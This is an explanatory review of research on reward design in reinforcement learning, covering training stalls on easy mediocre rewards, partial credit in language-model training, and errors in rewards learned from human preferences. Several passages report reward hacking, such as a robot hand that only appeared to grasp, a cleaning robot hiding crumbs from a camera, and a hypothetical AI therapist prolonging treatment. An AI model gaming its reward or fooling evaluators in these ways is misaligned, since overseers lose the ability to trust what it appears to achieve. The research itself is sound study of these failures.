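As long as the bad answers pull the average reward below 0.8, the mediocre answer has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) describe the same process and work out when it stops. With three answers worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that nearly always gives the 0.9 answer moves towards the best one only if the best is at least four times as likely as the worst. They started a policy at 1% on the best answer, 5% on the middle one and 94% on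 the worst. Under ordinary policy gradient, it drifted towards the middle answer and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

The bad answers eventually become rare enough that the average reward exceeds the mediocre answer's reward. The mediocre answer's advantage then turns negative, and the best answer starts to gain probability. Earlier proofs guarantee that this simple kind of policy eventually reaches the best answer if training uses exact gradients. But while the policy is near the mediocre answer, the best answer's probability grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square, so if it starts half as high, recovery takes about twice as long. A training run with a fixed budget may end before the policy recovers.

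### How long the stall can last

*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) described this pull and likened it to a gravity well. According to Shang and colleagues, the paper showed that a policy already concentrated on a poor answer takes a long time to leave it. The paper did not establish when a policy becomes concentrated this way, or how severely.

The paper's Theorem 1 shows that an accurate reward can train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. It compares two training runs that start from the same policy. The possible answers are a best one, a mediocre one whose reward lies between the starting average and the maximum, and bad ones that score below the starting average. One run trains on the ground-truth reward. The other trains on a proxy that is identical except that it gives the mediocre answer the lowest possible reward. Each run lasts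 until the average ground-truth reward is within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. For any length of time $T$, if the best answer starts out rare enough, the run on the ground-truth reward takes at least $T$ longer than the run on the proxy.

The proof follows the worked example, with $p$ as the best answer's starting probability. Under the ground-truth reward, the mediocre answer's logit grows much faster than the best answer's, and the best answer's probability keeps falling at least until all answers other than the mediocre one have a combined probability of order $p^{14/13}$. By then the policy almost always gives the mediocre answer, so the average reward is almost equal to the mediocre reward and the updates are tiny. Moving away from the mediocre answer takes at least order $p^{-14/13}$ time. Under the altered proxy, the mediocre answer never has a positive advantage, the best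 answer gains probability from the start, and the run finishes in at most order $p^{-1}$ time. As $p$ shrinks, $p^{-14/13}$ grows faster than $p^{-1}$, so the difference between the two times has no upper limit.

The guaranteed ratio between the two times has no upper limit, but it grows slowly because the two exponents are close together. Making the best answer 8,192 times rarer only doubles it. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and a margin of 0.1, the bounds in the detailed version of the theorem guarantee a delay only when $p$ is below about $10^{-78}$. The theorem also applies only to starting policies that already strongly favor the mediocre answer. For these rewards, the mediocre answer must start with a probability of about 92% or more, and the best one with a probability below roughly one in a million. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the example above, where the mediocre answer began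 at 10%.

Simulations suggest that the stall occurs under much milder conditions than the proof requires. Shang and colleagues trained a policy with five answers and the same three rewards, giving the mediocre answer a starting probability of 50% and the best answer 5%, 10% or 15%. In each case the policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stagnated there, for longer when the best answer started rarer. When they scored the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. The pattern was similar when they trained on sampled answers instead of exact averages.

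### When the two answers resemble each other

In a real neural network, training cannot adjust one answer and leave the others alone. If $\phi(y)$ is the feature vector of answer $y$, the full equation is

$$\frac{dz(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{y' \neq y} \pi(y')A(y')\,\phi(y')\cdot\phi(y).$$

The sum adds the contributions of the other answers. The product $\phi(y')\cdot\phi(y)$ is positive when two answers have similar features, so a push towards one also raises the other. If their features point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the push lowers the other.

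In one simulation, the mediocre answer starts at 50% and the best at 5%, and the average reward is zero, so their advantages are 0.8 and 1. The best answer's feature vector has length 1.5, so its own reward raises its logit at a rate of $0.05 \times 1 \times 1.5^2$, or about 0.11. The dot product of the two answers' vectors is 1.06 when their features are similar and −1.06 when they are opposed, so the mediocre answer adds or subtracts $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 1.06$, or about 0.42. The best answer's logit therefore starts out rising at 0.54 with similar features and falling at 0.31 with opposed ones. As these rates suggest, the policy with opposed features stalled longer than one with unrelated features, while the policy with similar features reached the best answer without much trouble.

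Shang and colleagues proved that when the features are opposed, some starting policies never earn more than the mediocre reward, even though some settings of the network would make the best answer almost certain. When the features are very similar, following the advice to score the mediocre answer low backfires. Training then makes both the mediocre answer and the best answer less likely, and the policy never settles on the best answer.

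When designers reward intermediate steps, the effect may depend on how much those steps have in common with a full solution. A half-finished proof that uses the right method plausibly has a lot in common with the finished proof, so rewarding it may help. A lucky guess at the final number could earn the same partial reward but may have little in common with a proper solution, so training could get stuck on guessing.

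### Which errors in a reward do harm

Shang and colleagues classify errors in a proxy reward by how they affect the ground-truth reward during training. The usual measure of a reward model counts how often it ranks two answers in the wrong order, and treats every mistake alike. They tested their categories on 13 reward models to see whether they were a better guide to a model's quality.

| Error in the proxy | Condition | Effect |
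|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | None | Harmful, because the optimum changes |
| A bad answer scores between the starting average and the best answer | The policy produces it more often than the best answer | Harmful, because training can stall |
| A mediocre answer scores too low | The policy produces it more often than the best answer | Can be beneficial, because it removes the stall |
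| An answer other than the best gets a wrong score below the starting average | Features broadly agree with the rewards | Usually benign, because the answer doesn't gain probability |
| An answer gets a wrong score of any size | The starting policy almost never produces it | Benign if training is short enough |

The last row is the most relevant to whether ease matters more than size. Suppose the proxy and the ground-truth reward differ only on a set of rare answers. Shang and colleagues proved that a policy trained on the proxy stays within a chosen distance $\delta$ of one trained on the ground truth, up to time $T$, if the starting probability of that set is at most

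$$\frac{2\delta}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest error in the set, $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector, and the distance between the policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of answers. This holds because, under a softmax policy, the probability of a rare set grows at a rate at most proportional to its current value. A large error on an answer that the policy never gives may therefore do less damage than a small error on one it gives often. Egashira and colleagues' runs fit this, since rewarding rare word sequences usually had less influence than rewarding common ones.

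The result applies much less widely as training gets longer. With $B = 1$, each extra unit of time reduces the permitted starting probability by a factor of about 22,000. If the rare answer has the highest proxy score, enough training can still make it the most likely answer.

None of these results depends on how the reward was produced. A hand-written formula and a reward model that assign the same scores produce the same updates. But a learned reward could differ from a hand-written one in which answers it scores too highly, and the theory doesn't cover that difference.

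### Games with a tempting first reward

The clearest experiments come from games in which the score is exactly what the designers want the agent to maximise. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained five agents on each of four games built to mislead players. They used A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic), a policy gradient algorithm that uses a second learned function to estimate the average return. Training lasted 5 million frames. In earlier tests with 20 million frames, agents had normally converged within 2 million, so too little training is unlikely to explain the results in most of the games.

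In DeceptiCoins, the agent starts beside a short path with some gold coins. A second path, further away, has more. Once the agent enters either path, it cannot go back. The game has three levels, which repeat this choice on larger and larger maps. On the smallest, the agents found the better path and scored 5.0. On the second, they took several times longer to find it and averaged 3.79. On the third, they settled on the nearby coins and scored 2.0, while one planning program, which could simulate moves before making them, scored 4.0. An untrained agent moving at random is likely to enter the nearby path, so the reward there is easy in the sense that the starting policy already earns it often.

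In the game Flower, seeds worth nothing grow into flowers worth up to 10 points, and a new seed starts growing after each harvest. The agents' scores rose as they learned where the flowers were, then fell once they harvested so quickly that nothing had time to grow. They averaged 229 points, compared with 605 for the best planning program. Flower is less clear evidence than DeceptiCoins that training settles on an easy reward over a better one, because if the training discounts later points, picking a small flower now can count for more in the agent's objective than in the final score.

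A small early loss can mislead an agent just as a small early gain can. In the game Invest, three bankers take a few points and return more after a delay. Untrained agents bumped into all three by accident and scored fairly well. Early in training, they learned to avoid the immediate loss, and their scores fell as they gave up the bankers one by one. Later they went back to the banker with the shortest wait and ignored the other two, even though one of those offered the best return. They averaged 70 points, while the best planner averaged 190.

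Bontrager and colleagues designed the games as traps, so the results don't show how often ordinary tasks contain such traps. They also tested just one learning algorithm, with its standard settings. The planning programs are only a rough comparison, since they had a simulator and no training. Still, the scores show that better play was possible, and the agents had an accurate reward.

### A reward of 0.01

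The distracting reward can be much smaller than the coins beside the starting point. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a chain of states with a goal 20 states to the right of the start. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and in one version of the task, a state to the left of the start gives 0.01. The best policy is to ignore the smaller reward, because even collecting it on all 40 steps of an episode would yield at most 0.4, while reaching the goal is worth about 0.8 after discounting.

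Devidze trained two standard kinds of agent, with 20 runs per condition, and compared several methods of adding an extra reward to speed up learning. Three of these methods learned the extra reward from the agent's own experience during training. With the distraction present, all three could fail or produce a worse policy. In another task, a neural-network agent had to pick the right key out of ten before going to a goal, and received a reward of 0.01 for reaching the goal without it. The same three methods did worse on this task than using no extra reward.

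Devidze's explanation is that the small reward creates a local optimum, a policy that every slight change makes worse, and that the extra learned reward can push the agent further towards it. If an agent has so far found only the 0.01 reward, the method has little else to reinforce. The extra rewards were learned from the agent's own returns rather than from human judgements, so they fall somewhere between a hand-written reward and a reward model. They still show that learning a reward during training can amplify a tiny distraction.

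### Partial credit for half of a task

Language models can also settle on an easy reward when developers reward incomplete answers. In the experiment with two constraints per instruction, Shang and colleagues wanted answers that met both. They added the same pair of constraints to 4,000 prompts and trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling 96 answers to each prompt. Besides the reward of half a point for each constraint met, they tried one that gave 1 point only when an answer met both.

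When the model began by meeting one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could leave it meeting only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. Two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families, behaved similarly. When the model began by meeting the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work.

Suppose GRPO samples 96 answers, of which 48 meet only the easy constraint, one meets both and 47 meet neither. Under partial credit, the complete answer has an advantage of about 2.8 and each half-complete answer about 0.9. The 48 half-complete answers have a combined advantage of 44, so most of the update goes towards meeting the easy constraint. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the complete answer has an advantage of 9.7 and the other 95 have −0.1 each, so the update doesn't favour meeting only the easy constraint.

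Partial credit can leave the model stalled at one constraint, but the all-or-nothing reward teaches nothing until the model produces an answer that meets both. In the lopsided case, the all-or-nothing reward taught both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. For some other lopsided pairs, the model learned both constraints quickly from partial credit but failed to learn them from the all-or-nothing reward, often because its initial chance of meeting both was close to zero.

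### When a short answer pays more than a correct one

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, reports a similar problem in models trained to solve mathematics problems briefly. An answer earned 1 point for being correct and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. In training runs of 500 steps, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward dropped. The correctness reward later recovered, so this model did not settle permanently on the easy reward.

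An obvious fix is to give the length reward less weight. Liu and colleagues tried this with the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They conclude that when one objective is much easier than another, a model often maximises the easier one whatever the weights.

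That may be right, but the size of the rewards could explain the same pattern. Suppose a short answer to a hard problem is correct 20% of the time and a long one 50% of the time. With a length weight of 1, the short answer earns 1.2 on average and the long one 0.5. At a weight of 0.5, the short answer still earns more, 0.7 to 0.5. At 0.25, it earns 0.45 and loses. In general, writing past the limit earns more reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the length weight. With a weight of 0.5 or more, that must be rare. The reward may therefore have made short answers the best policy. If so, the experiment shows a changed optimum and gives little evidence about whether models are drawn to easy rewards. The early surge in the length reward is better evidence that they are, because it shows which reward the model learned first.

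The remedy that Liu and colleagues tested pays for the easy objective only when the answer meets the hard one. If $r_{\text{easy}}$ and $r_{\text{hard}}$ are the two rewards and $t$ is a threshold, the conditioned reward is

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A short wrong answer now earns nothing. In the example, with both weights at 1, the short answer earns 2 points 20% of the time, or 0.4 on average, while the long answer still averages 0.5. The conditioned reward removes the easy partial reward that training could settle on and also changes which answer scores best, so it can help whether the problem was in the training or in the reward itself.

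Liu and colleagues tested this with GRPO and with their own algorithm, GDPO. GRPO adds the rewards before it compares answers. If it samples two answers to a prompt, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, so earning both rewards counts no more than earning one. GDPO standardises each reward separately before adding them, which preserves the difference.

| DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME | Correct answers | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
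|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Conditioning the length reward kept it from rising sharply at the start of training and made the early drop in correctness much smaller. On AIME, it recovered some of the accuracy lost under GRPO, and with GDPO the model ended up more accurate than before training and gave much shorter answers. The benefit depended on the algorithm, and on the four other mathematics tests GRPO never did better with the conditioned reward than with the separate one. Changing the weight had a more consistent effect once the reward was conditioned, with lower weights reliably producing more long answers.

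A conditioned reward has the same weakness as all-or-nothing credit: a model that hardly ever meets the hard objective would receive neither reward. It works for a model that already solves many of its problems, as this one did.

### Ways out of the trap

One compromise is to train with partial credit first and switch to all-or-nothing credit later. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues (2026) in which this gave better results than all-or-nothing credit from the start, on tasks where the starting model almost never gave a fully correct answer. Partial credit helps the model learn to produce complete answers, and the switch then removes the reward for incomplete ones.

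Better exploration can also help, by making the agent try the rare behaviour more often. In the chain experiments, Devidze got the best results by combining a self-taught reward with a bonus that shrinks as the agent revisits a state. A theorem for a simplified learner, on a chain without the distracting reward, shows how large the gain can be. With 20 states to the right of the start and 40 to the left, the learner needs on average at least 524,288 steps to find the best policy without any bonus, and at least as many with only the self-taught reward. It needs 1,240 with only the exploration bonus and at most 62 with both. Real agents are more complicated than this learner, and an exploration bonus can itself distract an agent, as it did the one that could not leave the flashing screen.

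Developers can also change the update instead of the reward. Mei and Osband multiply each answer's contribution by a factor that depends on its advantage and its *surprisal*, which is higher the less likely the policy was to give that answer. Rare answers keep most of their influence if their advantage is positive and lose nearly all of it if their advantage is negative. The simplest version drops every answer with a negative advantage. The bad answers keep the mediocre one attractive, so removing them lets the best answer gain on it almost everywhere near the trap. The proven upper bound on the escape time then grows only with the logarithm of how much likelier the wrong answer was at the start.

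They tested the change on three answers worth 1, slightly less than 1, and 0, starting the policy with about 94% probability on the middle one. As the gap between the two good answers narrowed from 0.5 to 0.01, the time ordinary policy gradient took to escape the middle answer grew faster than the inverse of the gap. With the new update, it grew roughly in proportion to that inverse. They also trained a small neural network to give every handwritten digit the same wrong label, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then rewarded it for correct answers. After 10,000 steps of this second phase, networks using ordinary policy gradient made more mistakes the longer they had been trained on the wrong label. With the new update, the length of that earlier training made no visible difference.

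The same change can also make training settle on a worse policy than it otherwise would. Mei and Osband give an example with two equally likely situations and a single parameter that sets the probability of a certain action in both. The action earns 10 in one situation and loses 100 in the other, so the best policy is never to take it, and ordinary policy gradient learns this. The version that ignores negative advantages settles on taking the action one time in eleven, for an average loss of about 4 points, because it discards most of the evidence that the action is harmful. The proof for separate logits doesn't cover large language models, which share their parameters across all prompts, but the digit networks also shared their parameters and recovered well.

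## How misleading signals enter a reward learned from people

In most of the failures described so far, a designer rewarded an intermediate step and didn't foresee how an agent would collect the reward. With human feedback, the designer doesn't have to choose which steps to reward. Someone comparing two attempts at a boat race only has to notice that one boat finished and the other went in circles, without deciding how many points a target is worth.

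Clark and Amodei suggested this remedy in 2016, in the OpenAI post that described the circling boat. They thought a very small amount of feedback on the boat's behaviour might have prevented the circling.

The way developers fit a reward model supports the idea. They usually add up the learned rewards of the steps in each stretch of behaviour, then use the Bradley–Terry formula to predict from the totals which stretch people will prefer. If people nearly always choose a finished race over an equally long spell of circling, a reward model that gives circling the higher total predicts their choices badly, and fitting will correct it. A hand-written reward isn't corrected until its designer notices the problem.

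But fitting corrects only the errors that affect comparisons people have made. Clark and Amodei warned that a neural network that extrapolates a reward to new situations could give some of them high reward even though they match no sensible goal. People who judge game and robot agents also usually compare short clips rather than whole attempts. A few seconds in the lagoon can look like skilful driving, so the evaluator has to guess what the agent does after each clip ends.

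### When people reward a promising position

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away. The rewards within each clip add up to −2, which is called the clip's *partial return*. In the usual choice model, people compare partial returns, so they would pick each clip half the time. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) suspect that most people would pick the clip that gets closer to the goal.

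Marklund and Van Roy proposed a choice model that allows for this in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). In their model, people compare *bootstrapped returns*. The bootstrapped return of a clip that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$ is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V_*(s_T),$$

where $r$ is the ground-truth reward and $V_*(s_T)$ is the value of the last state, or how promising it is. The probability of choosing one clip over another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with bootstrapped returns as the scores.

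Marklund and colleagues then asked what happens when people choose in this way but developers fit a reward model that assumes partial returns. Their Theorem 2 covers the shortest possible clips, which contain one move. Both clips in a pair start in the same state $s$, and one ends in state $a$ and the other in state $b$. The argument has four steps:

1. The person compares $r(s) + V_*(a)$ with $r(s) + V_*(b)$. The shared start cancels, so her choice depends only on $V_*(a) - V_*(b)$.
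2. The developers' model adds the learned rewards of both states in each clip. It compares $\hat r(s) + \hat r(a)$ with $\hat r(s) + \hat r(b)$, so its prediction depends only on $\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)$.
3. With unlimited data, fitting makes the predicted probabilities equal the real ones, which requires $\hat r(a) - \hat r(b) = V_*(a) - V_*(b)$.
4. If a chain of such comparisons connects every state to every other, the same equation holds for any two states.

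The learned reward is therefore the value function plus a constant, so the reward for being in a state measures how promising that state is.

Theorem 3 applies this result to the environment with a common state, a middle state and a goal. If the goal is worth 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100, the learned rewards are as follows, with the common state's reward set to zero.

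| State | Ground-truth reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 18.6 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 |

Under the learned reward, staying in the middle state earns 18.6 per step, while always moving on earns about 0.38. The best policy under the learned reward is again the worst one under the ground truth. The theorem holds for any chance $\varepsilon$ of leaving the common state between 0 and 1, as long as the goal's reward exceeds $(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\varepsilon^2)$, which is only about 1.08 when $\varepsilon$ is 1/15. With that $\varepsilon$ and a goal reward of 20, the learned reward does harm even though the hand-written bonus of 2 did not.

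No real dataset would be large enough to measure a difference of 18.6, because people would choose the less promising clip only about once in 120 million comparisons. But the result doesn't depend on measuring it exactly. As long as the model correctly estimates the small difference between the middle state and the goal, staying in the middle becomes the best policy once that state scores just 0.012 more than the common state.

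The restriction to very short clips matters more. A longer clip contains more of the ground-truth reward, so the fitted reward becomes a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe harm in that case too, because even slight mixing can cause it in this environment. They haven't proved this, and they think their formal definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards.

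Their practical example is a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists treat the disorder by having patients resist a compulsion, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. If developers fit a reward model to choices between transcripts of such sessions, a successful one-minute exercise may get a high reward because it is a sign of progress. But a patient who recovers stops coming, which ends the rewards, so the AI therapist could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

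A signal of this kind is easy in the sense that the agent can collect it repeatedly. The starting policy may also earn it often, because an agent usually passes through promising states before it reaches the goal. A badly placed shaping reward creates the same pattern, but here nobody decided to reward the intermediate step.

### When the learned reward measures mistakes

A similar misunderstanding can be almost harmless. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume that people choose the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. The regret of a single action is the expected return of the best policy minus the expected return of taking that action and then following the best policy. The negative of this number is the action's *optimal advantage*, which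 is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The advantage in policy gradient training is instead relative to the policy's current average.

If people choose by regret but developers fit a model that assumes they choose by partial return, the learned reward for each action is its optimal advantage. When this reward is learned exactly, the agent's total reward can never exceed zero, and it reaches zero only if the agent always takes a best action. The best policies are therefore the same as under the ground-truth reward. Knox and colleagues show that the learned reward is the ground-truth reward with potential-based shaping, using each state's value as its potential.

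The outcome is so different in Marklund and colleagues' example because of what the reward model scores, not because of the choice model. When two clips start in the same state and each action has only one possible result, the two choice models predict exactly the same choices, because the value of the starting state cancels. Marklund and colleagues' reward model scores states, so the credit for reaching the middle state becomes a reward for every step spent there. Knox and colleagues' model scores actions in states, so it can score reaching the middle state and staying there separately. In the three-state example, the optimal advantage of staying in the middle is about −1.2.

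Real reward models learn only approximate scores, and the approximation can reward an agent for going in loops. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step. A step towards the goal has an optimal advantage of 0, and a step back has −2, because the agent loses a point for that step and another for undoing it. If all clips have the same length, adding 1.2 to every score doesn't change the model's predictions of people's choices. But the scores are now 1.2 and −0.8, so a step forward and a step back add up to 0.4. An agent that maximises this reward will keep moving back and forth and never reach the goal.

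Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, with choices generated by a program that followed the regret model. They compared an agent that treated the learned scores as rewards and maximised their total with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the difference matched the researchers' prediction, which was based on whether any loop had a positive total. The agent that maximised total reward avoided finishing when a loop had a positive total and headed for an ending when every loop had a negative one, even in tasks where continuing forever was best.

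Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for each extra step, moved the best score in each state closer to zero but didn't fully remove the error. But in most runs, the mistaken assumption didn't affect performance. In a separate test with many comparisons, agents learned faster from the learned scores than from the ground-truth reward. When the error does harm, it again creates a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly.

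### How people actually choose

These results depend on the choice model, so it matters how well each model describes people. In their 2022 study, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online for a delivery game in which a vehicle gained 50 points for reaching its destination and usually lost 1 point per move. Participants chose between short stretches of driving. Regret predicted their choices better than partial return did, and rewards fitted with the regret model also led to better policies.

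This supports the claim that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip, but it doesn't establish that they calculate regret. Calculating regret requires them to recognise the best action, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely when the evaluator has little expertise. *SP3O* (2026) proposes an intermediate model, in which the evaluator only has to understand what the policy under evaluation is likely to do next.

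People can also be wrong about what an action leads to. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* gives an example of a person with false beliefs about how an agent moves along a row of cells. The fitted reward is high for moving left from the leftmost cell, but that move actually leaves the agent where it is and reduces its true reward. The agent can repeat such a move any number of times, so a false belief can also produce a repeatable misleading signal.

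The way developers ask for judgements also affects how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants the rules of the delivery game and asked them to compare paths. About 40 people saw each path's partial return, a similar number saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but their choices became more consistent with whichever measure they saw.

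Training smaller groups to apply one of the measures had a similar effect. When other participants learned a measure in one game and then judged another, only those trained on partial return clearly shifted towards it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring. The interface therefore partly determines how much anticipated success enters a learned reward. However, all these participants knew the ground-truth reward, and developers collecting feedback on a real product have no such formula to teach.

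The difference between the two choice models matters less for ordinary chatbot training. If one answer makes up the whole episode, there is no later state whose value an evaluator could mistake for reward. Knox and colleagues show that the usual method for training language models follows from either one. The difference would matter again if developers added up learned rewards over a long conversation or a task with many steps.

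### When a feature merely accompanies success

Even if people judge perfectly, a reward model can reward the wrong part of what they liked. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* with three simulated robots. One moved the tip of its arm to a target, one fed a patient with a spoon, and one scratched an itch on a patient's arm.

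A program stood in for human evaluators, comparing every pair among 324 attempts (52,326 comparisons) and always choosing the one with the higher ground-truth reward. The attempts came from a skilled policy that took random actions with varying frequency, so they ranged from very good to useless. The fitted reward models predicted new choices of the same kind with 93% to 98% accuracy, but the policies trained on them did badly.

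| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the failing policy trained on it above the successful policy trained on the ground-truth reward. In the reaching task, for example, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4. The learned reward therefore favoured different behaviour from the ground-truth reward, and stalled training can't explain the failures.

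The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training attempts, those with faster rotation had slightly higher reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This had little effect on its predictions for the training data, where speeds were moderate, but the error grows as the agent spins faster. For example, if a reward model adds 0.1 for each unit of speed and the data contain speeds up to 5, the error is at most 0.5. An agent that learns to spin at 100 receives 10 from the same weight.

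The feeding robot moved its spoon behind the patient's head. Nearly all attempts in the data approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favour moving the spoon further in that direction instead of bringing it close to the mouth. The misleading feature here, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, mattered to the ground-truth reward. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot but didn't help the feeding robot.

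In one condition, the program made mistakes of the kind that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, most often when comparing attempts of similar quality. Fewer than 3% of its labels were wrong, but the trained policies did much worse, even though the reward models' accuracy stayed high. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues found that the reward model fitted to these labels was closer to the ground truth on the original attempts than one fitted to perfect labels, but further from it on the behaviour that policies later produced.

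Random errors in the comparisons used to fit a reward model can become misleading signals, unlike random errors in the reward itself. After fitting, the network gives the same behaviour the same score every time, so a policy can exploit any mistake the network has learned.

The optimistic case for human feedback relies on people rejecting bad behaviour once they see it. Tien and colleagues tested a version of this. After initial training, they collected ten attempts from the newest policy, compared them with each other and with older attempts, and updated the reward model and the policy. They repeated this 50 times, but the policies still performed poorly. Adding a penalty for moving away from the behaviour in the original data didn't help either. Tien and colleagues call the first test preliminary, and both tests used programmed labels, so neither rules out better results from a different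 schedule or from people who can explain what is wrong.

Such failures do not happen in every task. Tien and colleagues also trained a simulated runner whose ground-truth reward depended almost entirely on forward speed. With 780 comparisons, the reward model scored a bad policy above a good one. With 52,326, it gave the good policy 816 and the trained one only 191, so the remaining failure was in policy training. The scratching task was much harder to learn because success depended on a combination of contact, movement and force. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues gave the reward model a single input indicating whether the robot had scratched successfully.

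They suspect that reward models favour cues that involve only a few variables and hold consistently throughout an attempt. If so, signals that enter this way tend to be easy to detect. Whether they are easy in the other senses depends on the task. The spinning arm earned its reward at every step, but it reached speeds absent from the original data, so the starting policy probably earned little from spinning.

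Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built an example in which the misleading signal is easy in all three senses. An agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when the agent stops. In attempts where the agent goes straight to the goal, calm water predicts success, but the agent can produce calm water anywhere by standing still. With standard reward learning, the agent's average return over five runs in an otherwise empty room was 12.9, with a standard deviation of 8.2. Chen and colleagues attribute this wide variation mainly to how often the reward model relied on the wrong cue.

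### Simple cues that agents cannot exploit

A reward model can rely on the wrong cue without doing much harm. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined reward models directly instead of judging them by the policies trained on them. They used *saliency maps*, which show which parts of the input affect the score most, to guess what the models relied on, and then tested those guesses on altered inputs.

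In one environment, an agent earned 1 point for covering a goal square, which was in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The maps suggested that the reward model had learned a different rule, giving 1 if no goal square was visible and 0 otherwise. The two rules agree in this environment because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. When Michaud and colleagues removed the goal from the image, the model gave a score close to 1, though the agent had not reached a goal. When they showed two goals with the agent on one of them, the score was close to 0.

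Agents then trained in an environment that always had two goals. The scores were wrong throughout, but the agents did almost as well as those trained on the ground truth, because reaching a goal still scored slightly more than not reaching one. The rule would fail badly if the agent could find an object that deleted the goals, since using it would earn full reward.

In Seaquest, a submarine game, the reward model relied most on the score displayed on the screen. Changes in the display are very easy to detect, but the agent can cause them only by scoring points, so the displayed score is not a misleading signal in this game. Michaud and colleagues found that hiding the display made the learned reward much noisier, and the return of agents trained on it fell from 712 to 540. Without the display, the return of agents trained on the ground-truth reward also fell, from 1,746 to 934.

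These reward models were trained on the correct reward for each step rather than on human choices, which should have made the task easier. Their odd rules therefore came from the training data and the network, not from human bias. The experiments also show that a reward model's tendency to rely on simple cues doesn't by itself mean a policy will exploit them, because the policy also needs a way to produce the cues without doing the task.

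### When part of the behaviour is hidden

Finally, misleading signals can enter when either the reward model or the people whose choices it learns from lack information. Tien and colleagues tested the first case in the feeding task. The labels still depended on what happened to the food, but the reward model no longer received any information about it. Success fell from 97.3% with full information to 4.0%. The robot moved the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the ground-truth reward with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the robot could perform the task without the missing information, but the reward model needed it to learn what counted as success.

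The remaining signal was easy to earn reward from. Bringing the spoon close to the mouth is part of feeding, and the robot can collect the reward at every timestep the spoon is there.

In the second case, the evaluators can't see what happened. Suppose they watch a cleaning robot through a camera above the kitchen counter. A counter that looks clean usually is clean, so they reasonably choose clips that show one. But a robot that pushes the crumbs behind the toaster produces the same picture. A simulated robot hand trained on human feedback similarly learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp an object. People who rate chatbots have the same problem when they can't check a claim. They can also make errors when nothing is hidden, such as preferring answers that agree with them.

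Collecting more comparisons from the same camera cannot solve this problem. If two behaviours look identical on camera, people's choices contain no information about which is better, however carefully they judge. A second camera or an inspection of the kitchen might provide that information.

When people can't see part of what the robot does, ease also has an unusually direct effect on what it learns. Removing the crumbs and hiding them earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which one the robot learns. If the starting policy hides the crumbs in 10% of attempts and removes them in 1%, both behaviours have the same advantage, but under the simplified policy gradient equation the logit for hiding them grows ten times as fast. By the time nearly every counter looks clean, the robot is hiding the crumbs in most attempts. The advantages are then close to zero, and the reward doesn't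 push the robot towards real cleaning.

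## Game and robot agents trained on learned rewards

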